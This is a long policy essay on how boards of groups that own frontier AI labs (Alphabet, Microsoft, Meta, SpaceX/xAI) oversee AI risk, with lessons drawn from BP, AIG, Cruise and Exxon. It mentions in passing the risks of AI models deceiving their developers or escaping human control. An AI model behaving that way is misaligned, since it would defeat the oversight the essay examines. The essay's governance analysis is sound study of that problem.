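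Stand-alone developers have this problem too. OpenAI's directors had only one business to oversee in 2022, yet one of them learned informally that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 with the public in India. A group's size probably makes such gaps in the board's knowledge more common, but a chief executive can also withhold information from a small board.

Directors can bypass managers by questioning testers without the testers' bosses in the room, hiring outside experts or sending in the internal auditors. They can also require board approval before certain models are released. They are more likely to do these things if a few of them are specifically responsible for asking about AI.

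### Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft

For years, Alphabet's major risks were overseen by its board's audit and compliance committee, which also checks the accounts. In 2024 the investment firm Trillium proposed adding AI to the committee's written duties, but the board opposed the proposal and shareholders voted it down. The following year, Alphabet agreed to create a separate board committee for risk and compliance and to spend $500 million on compliance over ten years. It did so to settle a lawsuit from shareholders who accused its leaders of exposing the company to antitrust penalties. The lawsuit wasn't about AI safety, but a committee that doesn't check the accounts should have more time for other risks.

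Some Alphabet directors sit with Google's senior managers on the advisory AGI Futures Council. According to Google, its topics include technical safety and security, scientific "moonshots", ways to spread the benefits of AI, and international standards. Directors on the council can learn about a danger before any model poses it, and they get to know the people they would have to question in a crisis. However, they hear about the dangers from the managers they are supposed to oversee, and Google doesn't mention the council having its own staff.

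Shareholders can put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting, though the results don't bind the board. At Alphabet, Larry Page and Sergey Brin can defeat any proposal on their own, so the published percentages understate support among other shareholders. If the founders hold 52% of the votes and oppose a proposal that gets 12%, it won a quarter of the other votes. A proposal to give every Alphabet share one vote got roughly 31% in 2024, more than three-fifths of the votes the founders didn't hold. It still failed, as did a 2025 proposal for a human rights assessment of Alphabet's AI-driven advertising.

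Microsoft has no controlling shareholder, so its shareholder votes are easier to interpret. In December 2024, about 36% of votes supported a proposal for a report on how the company obtains data to train its AI, which is a lot for a proposal the board opposed. But investors have mostly asked about data, misinformation and advertising, and high support for such proposals doesn't show that they would accept delaying a profitable model because of a small risk of catastrophe. Microsoft's board assigns responsible AI to its environmental, social and public policy committee, which also covers several other large subjects.

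Meta's board has an audit and risk oversight committee, but its privacy committee is a more interesting model for AI. The US Federal Trade Commission required Facebook to create it in 2019 as part of a $5 billion settlement. Its members must be independent, and Mark Zuckerberg can't dismiss them on his own. An outside assessor reports to the committee every quarter. The committee also approves the company's privacy compliance officers, and only the committee can remove them. No AI developer in a larger group is known to give its safety testers this protection.

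### Musk's control of SpaceX

SpaceX's directors have less power than those of an ordinary company because they can't dismiss the chief executive, which is a board's strongest response to one who ignores a danger. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, the version of its prospectus dated 3 June 2026, Elon Musk is chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman. Only the holders of Class B shares can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director, and he owns most of those shares.

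Each Class B share has ten votes, while each Class A share sold to the public has one. The Class B holders also elect 51% of the directors by themselves, rounded up to a whole number, which would be five on a board of nine. They keep this right as long as any Class B share exists. Musk can also choose the other four directors while he has most of the votes overall. If he lost that majority but kept most of the Class B shares, the other shareholders could elect at most four of the nine.

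Because SpaceX is a controlled company, it doesn't need a majority of independent directors or fully independent committees for setting pay and choosing new directors. SpaceX told investors it would use some of these exemptions. The audit committee must still be independent, but its main job is to oversee the accounts. SpaceX also warned that some of its directors may have conflicts of interest because they work for Musk's other companies or sit on their boards.

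Even if SpaceX's board managed to block a dangerous AI project, Musk could start a similar one elsewhere, because the company's charter leaves him and his other companies free to compete with it. He would, however, need SpaceX's permission to use its models.

The Council of Institutional Investors, an association of pension funds and other large investors, objected to much of this three days before the shares began trading. In its letter, *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), the council asked for one vote per share, or at least for the extra votes to expire within seven years. It also asked for two-thirds of the directors to be independent and, if Musk remained chairman, for a lead independent director with a say over meeting agendas and the information that goes to the board. The letter was about investors' money and didn't mention AI safety,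 but the request about information would also help with safety, since a chairman who also runs the AI business can otherwise influence what the directors hear about it.

According to the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren urged the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates share sales, to delay the offering until SpaceX had made its concentrated governance clearer to investors. The offering went ahead on 12 June and raised $75 billion.

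People disagree about whether the listing made SpaceX's AI business more accountable. Open MIC's *The Case Against Multi-Class Share Structures for AI*, a brief for investors, warns that companies with multi-class shares leave powerful technologies to a few insiders "without any oversight". This is an overstatement, because regulators and courts can still act. An academic argued in CNA's *As SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic plan blockbuster IPOs* (2026) that a listing would expose AI labs to the scrutiny of public markets for the first time. The listing has made some information public, and without SpaceX's filings, outsiders wouldn't know how much it spends on AI or how much it has set aside for lawsuits, but shareholders who dislike what they read can do little except sell.

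### What SpaceX told investors about AI

A company that sells shares to the public has to describe what could go wrong, under the heading "risk factors". SpaceX's passage on the regulation of Grok and X deals mostly with content and privacy. SpaceX warns that Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes could produce explicit or exploitative material, and describes the Irish inquiry into Grok's use of personal data and an FTC inquiry into chatbots that act as companions to children. "AI deception" and cybersecurity appear in a long list of other risks. The passage does not describe how Grok might help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network, or how a model might escape human control.

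Before SpaceX published its prospectus, several AI safety groups tried to draw investors' attention to xAI's record. WIRED reported on a letter in which they argued that this record could complicate how investors saw the combined company. Guidelight AI Standards, a non-profit founded by former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler and former OpenAI policy adviser Page Hedley, co-wrote the letter. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, Encode AI and The Midas Project also signed it.

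Devin Kim, an engineer who left xAI in September 2025, sued xAI and SpaceX in June 2026, claiming that xAI had dismissed him for criticising its safety work. One of his concerns was that Grok could spread information about weapons of mass destruction. Neither company had commented when 凤凰网科技 published *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. If his allegations are true, xAI fired an engineer for warning about a catastrophic risk at a time when SpaceX's directors did not yet have any responsibility for the lab.

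SOC Investment Group, which advises union pension funds, complained to the SEC about a different omission. SpaceX's June filing didn't mention that most of xAI's co-founders had left between February and late March 2026, or that Musk had written that the company was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) notes that SOC owned no SpaceX shares and that SpaceX didn't immediately respond. SOC's main concern was whether the departures had made xAI less valuable. The departures also matter for safety, because a lab that loses most of its founders may lose the people who know its models best.

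Gaps in a prospectus are weak evidence about what directors discuss in private. Lawyers write risk factors largely to protect the company from investors' later claims that it hid something, so they tend to give the most detail on problems that have already led to investigations, such as Grok's images. A pandemic caused with the help of an AI model would hurt SpaceX's shareholders far more, but no regulator was investigating such a case in June 2026.

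### The duty of oversight in Delaware

Directors also have a legal reason to find out about serious dangers. Alphabet, Meta and Amazon were incorporated in Delaware in 2025, and Delaware's courts have developed a duty of oversight that applies to the whole board. Shareholders usually enforce it through a derivative suit, in which they sue the directors on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company.

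Directors' duty to oversee their company takes its name from Caremark, a health care company that paid about $250 million in penalties and repayments after prosecutors accused it of paying doctors to refer patients. In 1996 Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement between Caremark's directors and shareholders. He wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure important information reaches them. Delaware's Supreme Court adopted his approach in 2006. Directors break the duty if they make no real effort to set up a reporting system, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its warnings.

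Shareholders almost always lost such cases until *Marchand v. Barnhill* in 2019. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received several reports of contamination, but the board's minutes didn't show that the directors had heard about them. The board had no committee for food safety and no regular time to discuss it. The directors pointed out that the company had to follow government food rules and that managers briefed the board on general operations. The Delaware Supreme Court decided that this wasn't enough. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, so the directors had to make some effort to monitor it themselves.

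Two years later, a Delaware judge applied this reasoning to Boeing. A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight control software had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down after receiving false readings from a sensor.

Before the crashes, no committee of Boeing's board was responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee handled risk but concentrated on finance. The directors had no regular schedule for discussing safety and had not instructed managers to report to them on it. The board also had no reliable way to learn of employees' safety complaints. When managers did mention safety, they were often explaining its effect on production. After the first crash, the directors waited weeks before formally discussing it, and treated it largely as a publicity problem.

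In September 2021, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn refused to dismiss the case against Boeing's directors. She found that, if the shareholders' account was true, the directors had failed both parts of the test by setting up no system to monitor aircraft safety and by ignoring the first crash, which was an obvious warning. Neither the many engineers and regulators checking Boeing's aircraft nor the chief executive's occasional reports excused the board.

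The directors settled the case before trial for $237.5 million, without admitting wrongdoing. Their insurers paid the money to Boeing rather than to the families of the dead, because the directors' duty protects the company and its shareholders. Boeing also agreed to appoint a director with experience of aviation safety and an ombudsman for employees who raise concerns.

### How high the bar remains

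A board would probably pass the first part of the test if it had a committee for AI risk, put the subject on its agenda and read regular reports, even if the reports were poor. Shareholders would then have to prove that the directors knew about a serious problem and deliberately did nothing. Carelessness isn't enough, and most companies' charters protect directors from paying damages for it.

A group's directors may also be able to argue that AI safety was one risk among many, a defence that Blue Bell's directors lacked because the company sold only ice cream. Alphabet, for example, earns most of its money from advertising. The argument is weaker now that Google has built Gemini into search, its cloud services and its office software, but it might still work for an unfinished model that only researchers use.

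Delaware's judges are also more willing to blame directors for tolerating illegal conduct than for taking a business risk that turns out badly. In 2009, they dismissed most of a case against Citigroup's directors over the bank's huge mortgage losses. An AI company's safety framework consists mostly of voluntary promises, and a decision to release a risky model may look like an ordinary business decision. California's frontier AI law turns some of these promises into legal obligations, which may make directors easier to sue.

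The duty also applies to senior managers. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery decided that they must watch for serious problems in their own areas and report them upwards. If the head of an AI lab is an officer of the company and hides a dangerous test result from the board, shareholders might be able to sue that person too.

### Why Texas is different

SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024. Texas law lets listed companies restrict their shareholders much more tightly, and SpaceX has adopted most of the extra restrictions it allows.

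| | Alphabet (Delaware) | SpaceX (Texas) |
|---|---|---|
| Shares needed to bring a derivative suit | Any number, held since the events in question | 3% of the company, worth about $53 billion at the offering price |
| Shares needed to make a proposal | $2,000 worth, held for three years (2025) | 3% of voting shares, held for six months |
| What shareholders must prove about oversight | Directors made no good-faith effort to monitor a vital risk, or knowingly ignored warnings | A breach of duty involving fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers |
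| Who can dismiss the chief executive | The board | Holders of Class B shares |

Shareholders may combine their holdings to reach the 3% needed to sue, but a stake that size is worth $53 billion, about 70% of what SpaceX raised in its public offering. The pension funds that led the Boeing case owned far less than 3% of Boeing and couldn't have brought it under these rules. Anyone making a proposal at SpaceX must also solicit support from holders of at least 67% of the votes. Musk has more than 80%, so no other shareholder can meet that requirement without soliciting him.

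SpaceX has also banned shareholders from suing as a group or asking for a jury. They must bring claims in a specialist Texas business court or, in some circumstances, in private arbitration. Some of these rules may not survive a legal challenge. SpaceX told investors that a federal court had upheld a similar ownership threshold at another Texas company, but that nobody had yet tested the rule on proposals in court.

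Texas directors' oversight duties are less clear. A guest article on the merger with xAI in The D&O Diary (2026), a blog about directors' liability and insurance, argues that Texas hasn't adopted the same standard as Delaware, but that boards there should still monitor the risks at the core of their business. That is sensible advice, but a shareholder would struggle to enforce it, because a Texas court might not regard a failure to ask about safety, like that of Boeing's directors, as intentional misconduct.

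Texas law may discourage directors from asking whether Grok is breaking a law, because a director who ignores a clear warning might commit a knowing violation, while one who never hears of the problem hardly can. In Delaware, by contrast, directors can be sued for not knowing about a vital risk, following the Blue Bell and Boeing decisions.

### Would a safety committee have any power?

Boeing's case suggests that a group that owns a frontier AI lab should at least have a board committee for AI safety. The committee would do more if it had its own staff. Suppose three independent directors employed ten specialists at a total cost of $10 million a year. The specialists could read the full test results, talk to testers and order further tests from outside companies. If no one but the committee could dismiss them, they could contradict the head of the lab without risking their jobs. The cost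 would be about 0.005% of the $205 billion that Google said it might invest in 2026.

OpenAI's board has a safety and security committee, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, that can delay a release until the company deals with the committee's concerns. A similar committee on a group's board could also oversee how a model is used in the cloud business or a social network, where the lab's own safety staff may have no authority.

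A committee can only advise a founder who controls the board, even if its charter gives it a veto. Page and Brin can replace Alphabet's directors, and Musk can replace SpaceX's. The board that DeepMind's founders proposed for their lab would have had the same weakness.

This objection holds for a determined founder, but many dangerous decisions don't involve one. For example, a company may release a model too early because a product manager was in a hurry and nobody senior saw the test results. Page and Brin have left most of Alphabet's management to Pichai, and a committee could overrule him without their involvement. The objection hardly applies to Microsoft and Amazon, which have no controlling shareholder.

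Even an advisory committee can make a founder's decision riskier. If three directors put in writing that a model is too dangerous to release, the founder can't later claim ignorance, and the other directors have to decide whether to support a release that might get them sued. Those other directors might resign instead, which would alert investors and regulators. This pressure is much weaker at SpaceX, because few shareholders could sue.

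An outside regulator can limit a controlling shareholder's power over a board committee. Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's votes, but he can't abolish its privacy committee without breaking the FTC's order. In 2023 the FTC accused Meta of failing to comply fully with the order, and said that the outside assessor had found gaps in its privacy programme. Meta called the action a political stunt. The committee and the assessor evidently didn't prevent every problem, but the assessor's findings reached the FTC, which could act on them and wasn't under Zuckerberg's control.

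## How have other diversified firms governed hazardous divisions?

Boeing's directors failed to monitor aircraft safety even though aircraft were Boeing's main business. The top managers of BP, AIG, General Motors and Exxon oversaw a wider range of businesses, as Sundar Pichai does at Alphabet. Each of these companies had a serious accident or financial collapse in one part of the group, and investigators later described who had known about the danger.

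### BP and the Texas City refinery

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City restarted a unit that made ingredients for petrol. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower without letting any out. A gauge showed the level falling while it was rising, and a separate alarm failed to sound. The liquid overflowed and shot out of a vent stack that had no flare to burn it off. The vapour exploded, probably when a diesel truck backfired. The explosion killed 15 contractors working in and around temporary trailers, injured 180 people and caused losses of more than $1.5 billion, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007).

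The Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, urged BP to commission an independent inquiry, and BP paid for one led by James Baker, a former secretary of state. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker panel, examined how BP managed all five of its American refineries.

BP took over the Texas City refinery in 1999, when it merged with Amoco. It ran each refinery as a business unit under a leader who signed a "performance contract" with targets for costs, output and safety. Headquarters in London set the targets and left the leader to decide how to meet them.

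Amoco had a central group of specialists in process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and leaks. They reported to a senior vice president. After the two companies merged, BP broke up the group and gave most of its work to the business units. At Texas City, one manager and four coordinators then oversaw process safety for 33 oil and chemical units. Their work included overseeing the 1,500 to 2,000 changes that staff made there each year. The Baker panel concluded that BP had created "a number of weak process safety voices" with little influence on strategy.

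In 1999 BP's chief executive told the business units to cut their cash costs by at least 25% over three years. One refinery leader thought this was unsafe and refused to make the full cut. BP's Texas City refinery cut 23% in the first year, and reduced its capital spending on safe operation and legal compliance by 45%. In late 2004 BP's refining executives asked Texas City to cut its 2005 budget by another 25%. Three people had died at the refinery that year, and it had just made a profit of over $1 billion, more than any other BP refinery. Its leader objected and got less than half of the cut restored.

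BP disputed that the cuts caused the explosion. Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal probe cites budget cuts for BP plant blast* reports that the company's own investigation did not find that earlier budget decisions were a critical factor. The Baker panel couldn't establish whether BP had ever deliberately withheld safety funding to save money. Texas City spent a third more on maintenance in 2003 and 2004, though much of the increase went to repairing breakdowns.

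The Chemical Safety Board still has the better argument. In 2002, BP's own analysts blamed the refinery's poor condition on a decade of falling maintenance spending. That same year, BP engineers proposed connecting the vent stack to a flare, which would have burned the vapour safely, but managers chose a cheaper option.

### Injury rates and the reports to London

BP's managers thought safety was improving because fewer workers were getting hurt. In July 2004, the Texas City refinery reported its "best ever" injury rate. But annual leaks and spills there rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Falls and cuts happen often enough for a manager to see a trend within a year, whereas a refinery may go decades without a major explosion. Minor injuries and explosions also have different causes, so a rule about wearing gloves can prevent cuts without making a corroded pipe any less likely to fail.

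Bonuses made the problem worse. Half of the bonus at Texas City depended on costs and a tenth on safety, which BP measured only by the injury rate. Until 2003 the formula had also counted whether staff completed process safety work on time. After BP dropped that measure, the share of this work completed fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004. Other things changed in those years too, but the refinery's process safety manager blamed the new formula for the drop.

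People at the refinery knew it was dangerous. In January 2005, consultants who had surveyed 1,080 employees reported "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". The refinery's safety plan, dated eight days before the explosion, warned that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". Six days before the explosion, the refinery's leader told supervisors that safety performance so far that year might be the best ever.

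These warnings became vaguer as they were passed up to London. Staff at each level combined the refineries' annual safety reports into a shorter one, until readers could not tell how any single refinery was doing. The refining and marketing business's 2004 report to the chief executive described "real advancements" in safety and left out the three deaths at Texas City.

It is less clear what the directors were told. The Chemical Safety Board writes that the reports sent to BP's board didn't mention the refinery's three major accidents of 2004. But the Baker panel reprints part of a report in which managers told a board committee about one of them, a fire early that year. Managers also told the committee they would monitor leaks and overdue inspections, but left both out of later reports. The panel never met the directors and saw only parts of the committee's minutes, so it couldn't say whether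 the directors had asked for the missing figures.

Both investigations found fault with BP's directors. The panel said they had not ensured that managers put an effective process safety system in place, and it recommended that an independent monitor report to BP's board for at least five years. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board told BP to appoint a director with expertise in process safety.

The panel examined only BP's refineries. In April 2010, a well that BP's exploration business was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out and destroyed the Deepwater Horizon rig, killing 11 people. Executives had come aboard that day partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without a serious injury. In 2022, a fire killed two workers at the Toledo refinery, one of the five the panel had examined. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Investigation Digest* (2025) connects that accident with Texas City.

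### AIG Financial Products

AIG, one of the world's largest insurers, had about 116,000 employees. Around 400 of them worked for AIG Financial Products, a subsidiary that sold credit default swaps. The buyer of a swap pays a regular fee, and the seller promises to cover the loss if a particular bond isn't repaid. Customers trusted the subsidiary because AIG guaranteed its debts.

By 2007 the AIG unit's swaps covered roughly $500 billion and earned up to $250 million a year, according to the Bend Bulletin's *Behind AIG's crisis, a blind eye to risks* (2008). At that rate, a loss of 1% of the amount covered would have equaled about 20 years of earnings. Joseph Cassano, who ran the unit, assured analysts that the contracts were "very much handpicked".

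The unit's models estimated how likely the bonds were to default. But many of the contracts required AIG to hand over cash as security if the bonds lost market value or if AIG's own credit rating fell. AIG could therefore run out of cash even if its forecast of defaults was correct. In 2006 the unit stopped insuring new bonds backed by risky American mortgages but kept the contracts it had already sold.

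AIG did have people at headquarters to check the unit. In *Testimony of Robert E. Lewis Before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission*, Lewis (2010) describes setting up a group-wide risk department after becoming AIG's first chief risk officer in 2004. Cassano told investors in December 2007 that "not one dollar" of the business had escaped a second review by headquarters. But reviewing contracts one at a time doesn't show what happens if many customers demand cash in the same month. Lewis and several other senior executives later told investigators that they hadn't known the contracts let customers demand cash until customers began doing so in the summer of 2007.

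Joseph St. Denis, who was responsible for the unit's accounting policy, told a congressional committee that Cassano had also deliberately excluded him from valuing the swaps for fear that he would "pollute the process". St. Denis resigned in October 2007.

The swaps were hard to value because almost nobody traded them. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *AIG Statement Summary* (2010) describes a meeting on 29 November 2007 between AIG's executives and its outside auditor, PwC. According to PwC's notes, somebody pointed out that prices from the bank Goldman Sachs could mean a $5 billion loss for the quarter, and Martin Sullivan, AIG's chief executive, said this would wipe out the quarter's profits. Six days later, Cassano told investors that the swaps had lost about $1.5 billion. The figure would have been $5.9 billion without two adjustments, which AIG didn't disclose until February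 2008. By the end of that month, AIG put the loss at $11.1 billion, about 44 times what the swaps earned in a good year.

Sullivan said he had learned of the larger adjustment only in February, and two finance executives said they had found out in late January. Cassano said he had told all of them before the investor meeting, and several documents support him, including PwC's notes of the November meeting, which record him describing an adjustment that could be as large as 10%. If Cassano is right, headquarters knew about the adjustment and let investors hear the lower figure without an explanation; if not, the people responsible for AIG's accounts didn't know how it had calculated one of the most important numbers in them. The authorities investigated this and brought no charges.

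PwC concluded that AIG had a "material weakness" in its controls over the valuation. By mid-August 2008, AIG had handed over $16.5 billion in cash to the unit's customers. The government rescued the company in September and eventually committed up to $182 billion, though it later recovered all its money and made a profit.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission blamed AIG's collapse on poor governance as well as bad investments, citing "stunning instances of governance breakdowns and irresponsibility" (PropertyCasualty360, 2011). The law also contributed. Insurance Journal's *What the Financial Crisis Commission Concluded About AIG’s Failure* (2011) explains that AIG would have had to hold reserves against its credit default swaps if regulators had treated them as insurance. The commission also describes large losses from AIG's securities lending, which involved its ordinary life insurance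 companies.

### Cruise and General Motors

Cruise is the closest of these cases to a frontier AI lab because its product was an AI system. General Motors (GM) bought the self-driving car company in 2016 and ran it as a subsidiary with its own chief executive and a board chaired by GM's chief executive, Mary Barra. Honda and Microsoft also owned shares, as outside investors later did in Alphabet's Waymo. GM told shareholders that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030, but Cruise was losing around $2 billion a year.

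On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but hit her and stopped on top of her. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over after that kind of collision, so the car drove on for about 20 feet, dragging her underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

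Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what it had told the authorities. The firm addressed its report, published in January 2024, to the boards of Cruise and of the GM companies that owned it. It found that more than 100 Cruise employees, including senior managers, knew about the dragging by the day after the accident. That day, Cruise's staff met several government agencies and planned to show a video of the accident rather than describe it. In some meetings a poor internet connection interrupted the video, and nobody from Cruise described the dragging aloud. Cruise also left the dragging out of a written report to the federal car safety regulator. It gave journalists an incomplete account too, and didn't correct it after learning more.

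The lawyers blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. They did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive anyone. But Cruise had commissioned their review and was facing several government investigations at the time, so it had an interest in that conclusion. In November 2024, it admitted in a settlement with federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report. The lawyers investigated Cruise's dealings with officials rather than GM's supervision of Cruise, so they wrote much less about what Barra and GM's other directors knew.

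California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, after learning of the dragging from another agency. Cruise then took its driverless cars off the road nationwide. Its chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine other executives and cut about a quarter of its staff. GM's general counsel became one of Cruise's two presidents. Cruise also promised to appoint a chief safety officer who would report directly to its chief executive.

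GM funded Cruise through a long delay that might have bankrupted a start-up. Cruise kept its staff and software while it earned almost nothing, and in 2024 it began testing again with human drivers ready to take over. But in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise, GM stopped funding its robotaxis and moved the remaining engineers to driver-assistance systems for ordinary cars, citing cost and competition.

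GM could close its robotaxi business because its other products didn't depend on it. Alphabet would find it much harder to give up Google DeepMind because its main products need the lab's models. This dependence protects the lab from closure, but it also gives Alphabet more reason to keep using the models after an accident.

### Exxon after the Valdez spill

On 24 March 1989, the Exxon Valdez, a tanker owned by Exxon's subsidiary Exxon Shipping, ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal accident investigator, blamed a tired and overworked officer and a captain impaired by alcohol. It also criticised Exxon Shipping for failing to provide a fit captain and a large enough, rested crew. Exxon spent more than $2 billion on the clean-up and agreed to pay about $1 billion to settle government claims.

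Exxon responded in the early 1990s with a single safety system for all its businesses worldwide, the Operations Integrity Management System. Its 11 parts include assessing risks, training staff, controlling changes to equipment, and investigating accidents. Managers in each business are responsible for following the system and can no longer decide alone which safety practices are worth the money. Teams from elsewhere in the company periodically assess how well they follow it.

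Exxon's best evidence that the system worked is its decision in 2006 to abandon Blackbeard, a very deep well in the Gulf of Mexico. It had spent about $180 million on the well, but its drilling staff were worried about the extreme pressure, and it stopped before reaching the planned depth. Some investors thought Exxon had been too timid. Another company later drilled deeper at the same site without a blowout, so the danger may have been smaller than Exxon feared. Still, Exxon's engineers had persuaded the company to give up an expensive project before anything went wrong, while engineers at Texas City had been unable to persuade theirs to pay for a much cheaper flare.

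After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, several people held up Exxon as an example for the rest of the oil industry. Its record since 1989 looks better than BP's, but a good record over 20 years is weaker evidence than it seems. A company that averaged one catastrophe every 20 years would have a 37% chance of going 20 years without one. Many of Exxon's other figures are injury rates, the measure that misled BP.

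The new system was also in place in September 1998, when an explosion at a gas plant in Longford, Australia, killed two workers and cut off most of the gas supply to the state of Victoria for about two weeks. The plant belonged to Esso Australia, an Exxon subsidiary with a very low injury rate. A public inquiry found that Esso hadn't trained its operators to recognise the danger and had never carried out a planned study of the plant's hazards. The inquiry also described the safety system as repetitive and circular. About six months before the explosion, a team from Exxon had assessed the subsidiary favourably.

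In 2015, an explosion at ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, California, threw a large piece of debris close to a tank of highly toxic hydrofluoric acid. Nobody died. Federal investigators found that staff had relied on an old exception to the normal procedures without properly checking whether it was still safe. Exxon's system may well have made disasters less likely, but these two accidents show that a business can follow its parent group's paperwork and still miss a serious hazard.

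BP also had a group-wide safety policy, which dated from 1997 and gave managers 91 requirements to meet. When BP's auditors reviewed 35 of its business units in 2004, they found widespread tolerance of staff breaking basic safety rules. Since both companies had group-wide rules, Exxon's advantage more likely came from senior managers who enforced them and accepted the cost, though that is much harder for an outsider to verify than the existence of rules.

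### What the four cases have in common

At all four companies, managers had a reassuring measure of safety that missed the danger.

| Case | Who did the checking | What looked reassuring | What it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BP, Texas City | A small team at the refinery, with audits from elsewhere in BP | Falling injury rate | Leaks and worn-out equipment |
| AIG Financial Products | The unit's own staff and a risk department at headquarters | Low forecast of defaults | Demands for cash before any default |
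| Cruise | Staff inside the subsidiary, and regulators who relied on its reports | Fewer collisions per mile than human drivers | What a car might do after hitting someone |
| Exxon, Longford | Local managers, with assessments by teams from Exxon | Low injury rate and good marks from an assessment | A hazard that nobody had studied |

The measures were true, but Cruise had only enough data to compare minor collisions, and far too little to show that its cars were less likely than human drivers to kill someone. It reported in April 2023 that its cars had 54% fewer collisions than human drivers over their first million driverless miles. By the time of the accident, they had driven about 5 million. American drivers are involved in roughly one death for every 80 million miles, so even cars as dangerous as human drivers would have had only about a 6% chance of being involved in a death by then.

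An AI company could make a similar mistake with the share of harmful requests its model refuses. That share might rise from 98% to 99.9% because the model has become better at refusing common requests, such as those for insults or fake reviews. The company would learn little from this about whether the model could help an expert make a virus more dangerous, because hardly anyone asks for that. It would need a separate test for that risk, and a manager's bonus should not depend only on the refusal rate.

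Those who checked a business depended on it for information. AIG's headquarters relied on the unit's own valuation, and California's regulator relied on a video that Cruise presented as it chose. The Exxon team at Longford came from outside the subsidiary but had to judge it largely by its documents. Moving safety staff to headquarters, as Google has done with its AI responsibility team, doesn't solve this problem unless those staff can get the evidence themselves. AIG had Goldman's prices as an outside source but trusted its own model more. For an AI lab, the nearest equivalent to those prices is a test by an outside body that chooses its own questions and reports directly to the parent's directors.

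Somebody lower down usually knew about the problem. Staff at BP's Texas City refinery had written that a death was likely, and more than 100 people at Cruise knew about the dragging. The information stopped in different places. At BP it got lost in summaries, at AIG the head of the unit kept out an accountant who might have objected, and at Cruise many senior managers had it but failed to pass it on to regulators. A direct line from testers to the directors would have helped most at BP and less at Cruise, where the company's leaders already knew.

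The financial pressures differed too. BP's refinery was profitable, but headquarters wanted lower costs. AIG's unit had earned easy profits for years, so nobody had much reason to question it. Cruise was losing money and had promised rapid growth. A parent can therefore encourage risk whether a division makes or loses money. The studies of company ownership and safety don't suggest a simple rule either.

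### What doesn't transfer to AI

Oil companies had far more experience to learn from than AI developers do. The vent stack at BP's Texas City refinery had released flammable material eight times in the years before the explosion, and a regulator had called a similar one unsafe in 1992. Engineers agreed that a flare was safer. BP's managers mostly had to do what their industry already recommended. An AI lab has no equipment that most experts agree would stop a model from deceiving its developers, so even an attentive head office might not know what to pay for.

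Near misses are also harder to count in AI. A leak at a refinery has a time, a place and a volume. If a model gives someone part of a recipe for a weapon, the developer may never know whether that person was a chemist, a novelist or a terrorist. A group that copied Exxon's system today would have to decide for itself what counts as an incident, and a division could improve its record by choosing a narrow definition.

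AI is in some ways easier to test and repair than a refinery. Testers can run the same model a million times, changing one condition at a time, and keep a copy to return to after an accident. An oil company can't repeatedly blow up a refinery to find out which valve fails first. Once an AI developer finds a fault, it can often correct the model for all its customers within days, whereas BP had to inspect and repair its refineries one by one. The developer loses this last advantage if the weights leak or it has published them, because it can't recall the copies.

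A refinery explosion mostly hurts people nearby, whereas a flaw in a Gemini model can reach all the Google products built on it at once. BP's five refineries each had their own safety culture, so a bad decision at one didn't automatically spread to the rest. A company that relies on one model gets consistent safety work across its products but loses that protection.

### The trouble with studying failures

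Investigators write hundreds of pages about a company after a disaster and almost nothing about a similar company that avoids one. This makes it easy to mistake a common practice for a cause. Suppose 80 of 100 oil companies cut their safety budgets and five of the 100 later have an explosion. If four of those five had cut their budgets, the cuts would appear in 80% of the disaster reports, but 80% of the companies without an explosion would have made cuts too. To learn whether the cuts made explosions more likely, somebody would have to study the other 95 companies.

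Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were, a problem the Baker panel acknowledged when it read BP's old reports. The prediction that someone would be killed at Texas City looks damning because it came true within days, but a safety manager who wants a bigger budget has a reason to predict disaster every year. If directors stopped work after every such warning, they would close many plants that were safe.

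Comparing sites within one company helps to some extent, because they share a parent. In the panel's 2006 survey, 29% of operators at Texas City disagreed that BP told workers the results of accident investigations, compared with 3% at its Cherry Point refinery in Washington state. The panel described Cherry Point as very open and trusting. The two refineries had the same chief executive, board and bonus culture, so local managers must account for some of the difference. But the survey took place after the explosion, which may have made people at Texas City more critical. The panel also found overdue inspections at Cherry Point.

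The US Navy's nuclear reactor program is one of the few well-known successes in governing a hazardous division. A single office has controlled the reactors' design, safety rules and crew training since the 1950s. Its director normally serves for eight years, and so outlasts most of the admirals who might want a ship back at sea sooner. The Baker panel's report calls the program's safety record exemplary, though one panel member had run the office. An AI company could copy the director's long term more easily than the Navy's freedom from having to sell anything or meet a quarterly profit forecast.

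## Whom does the law hold responsible, the division or the group?

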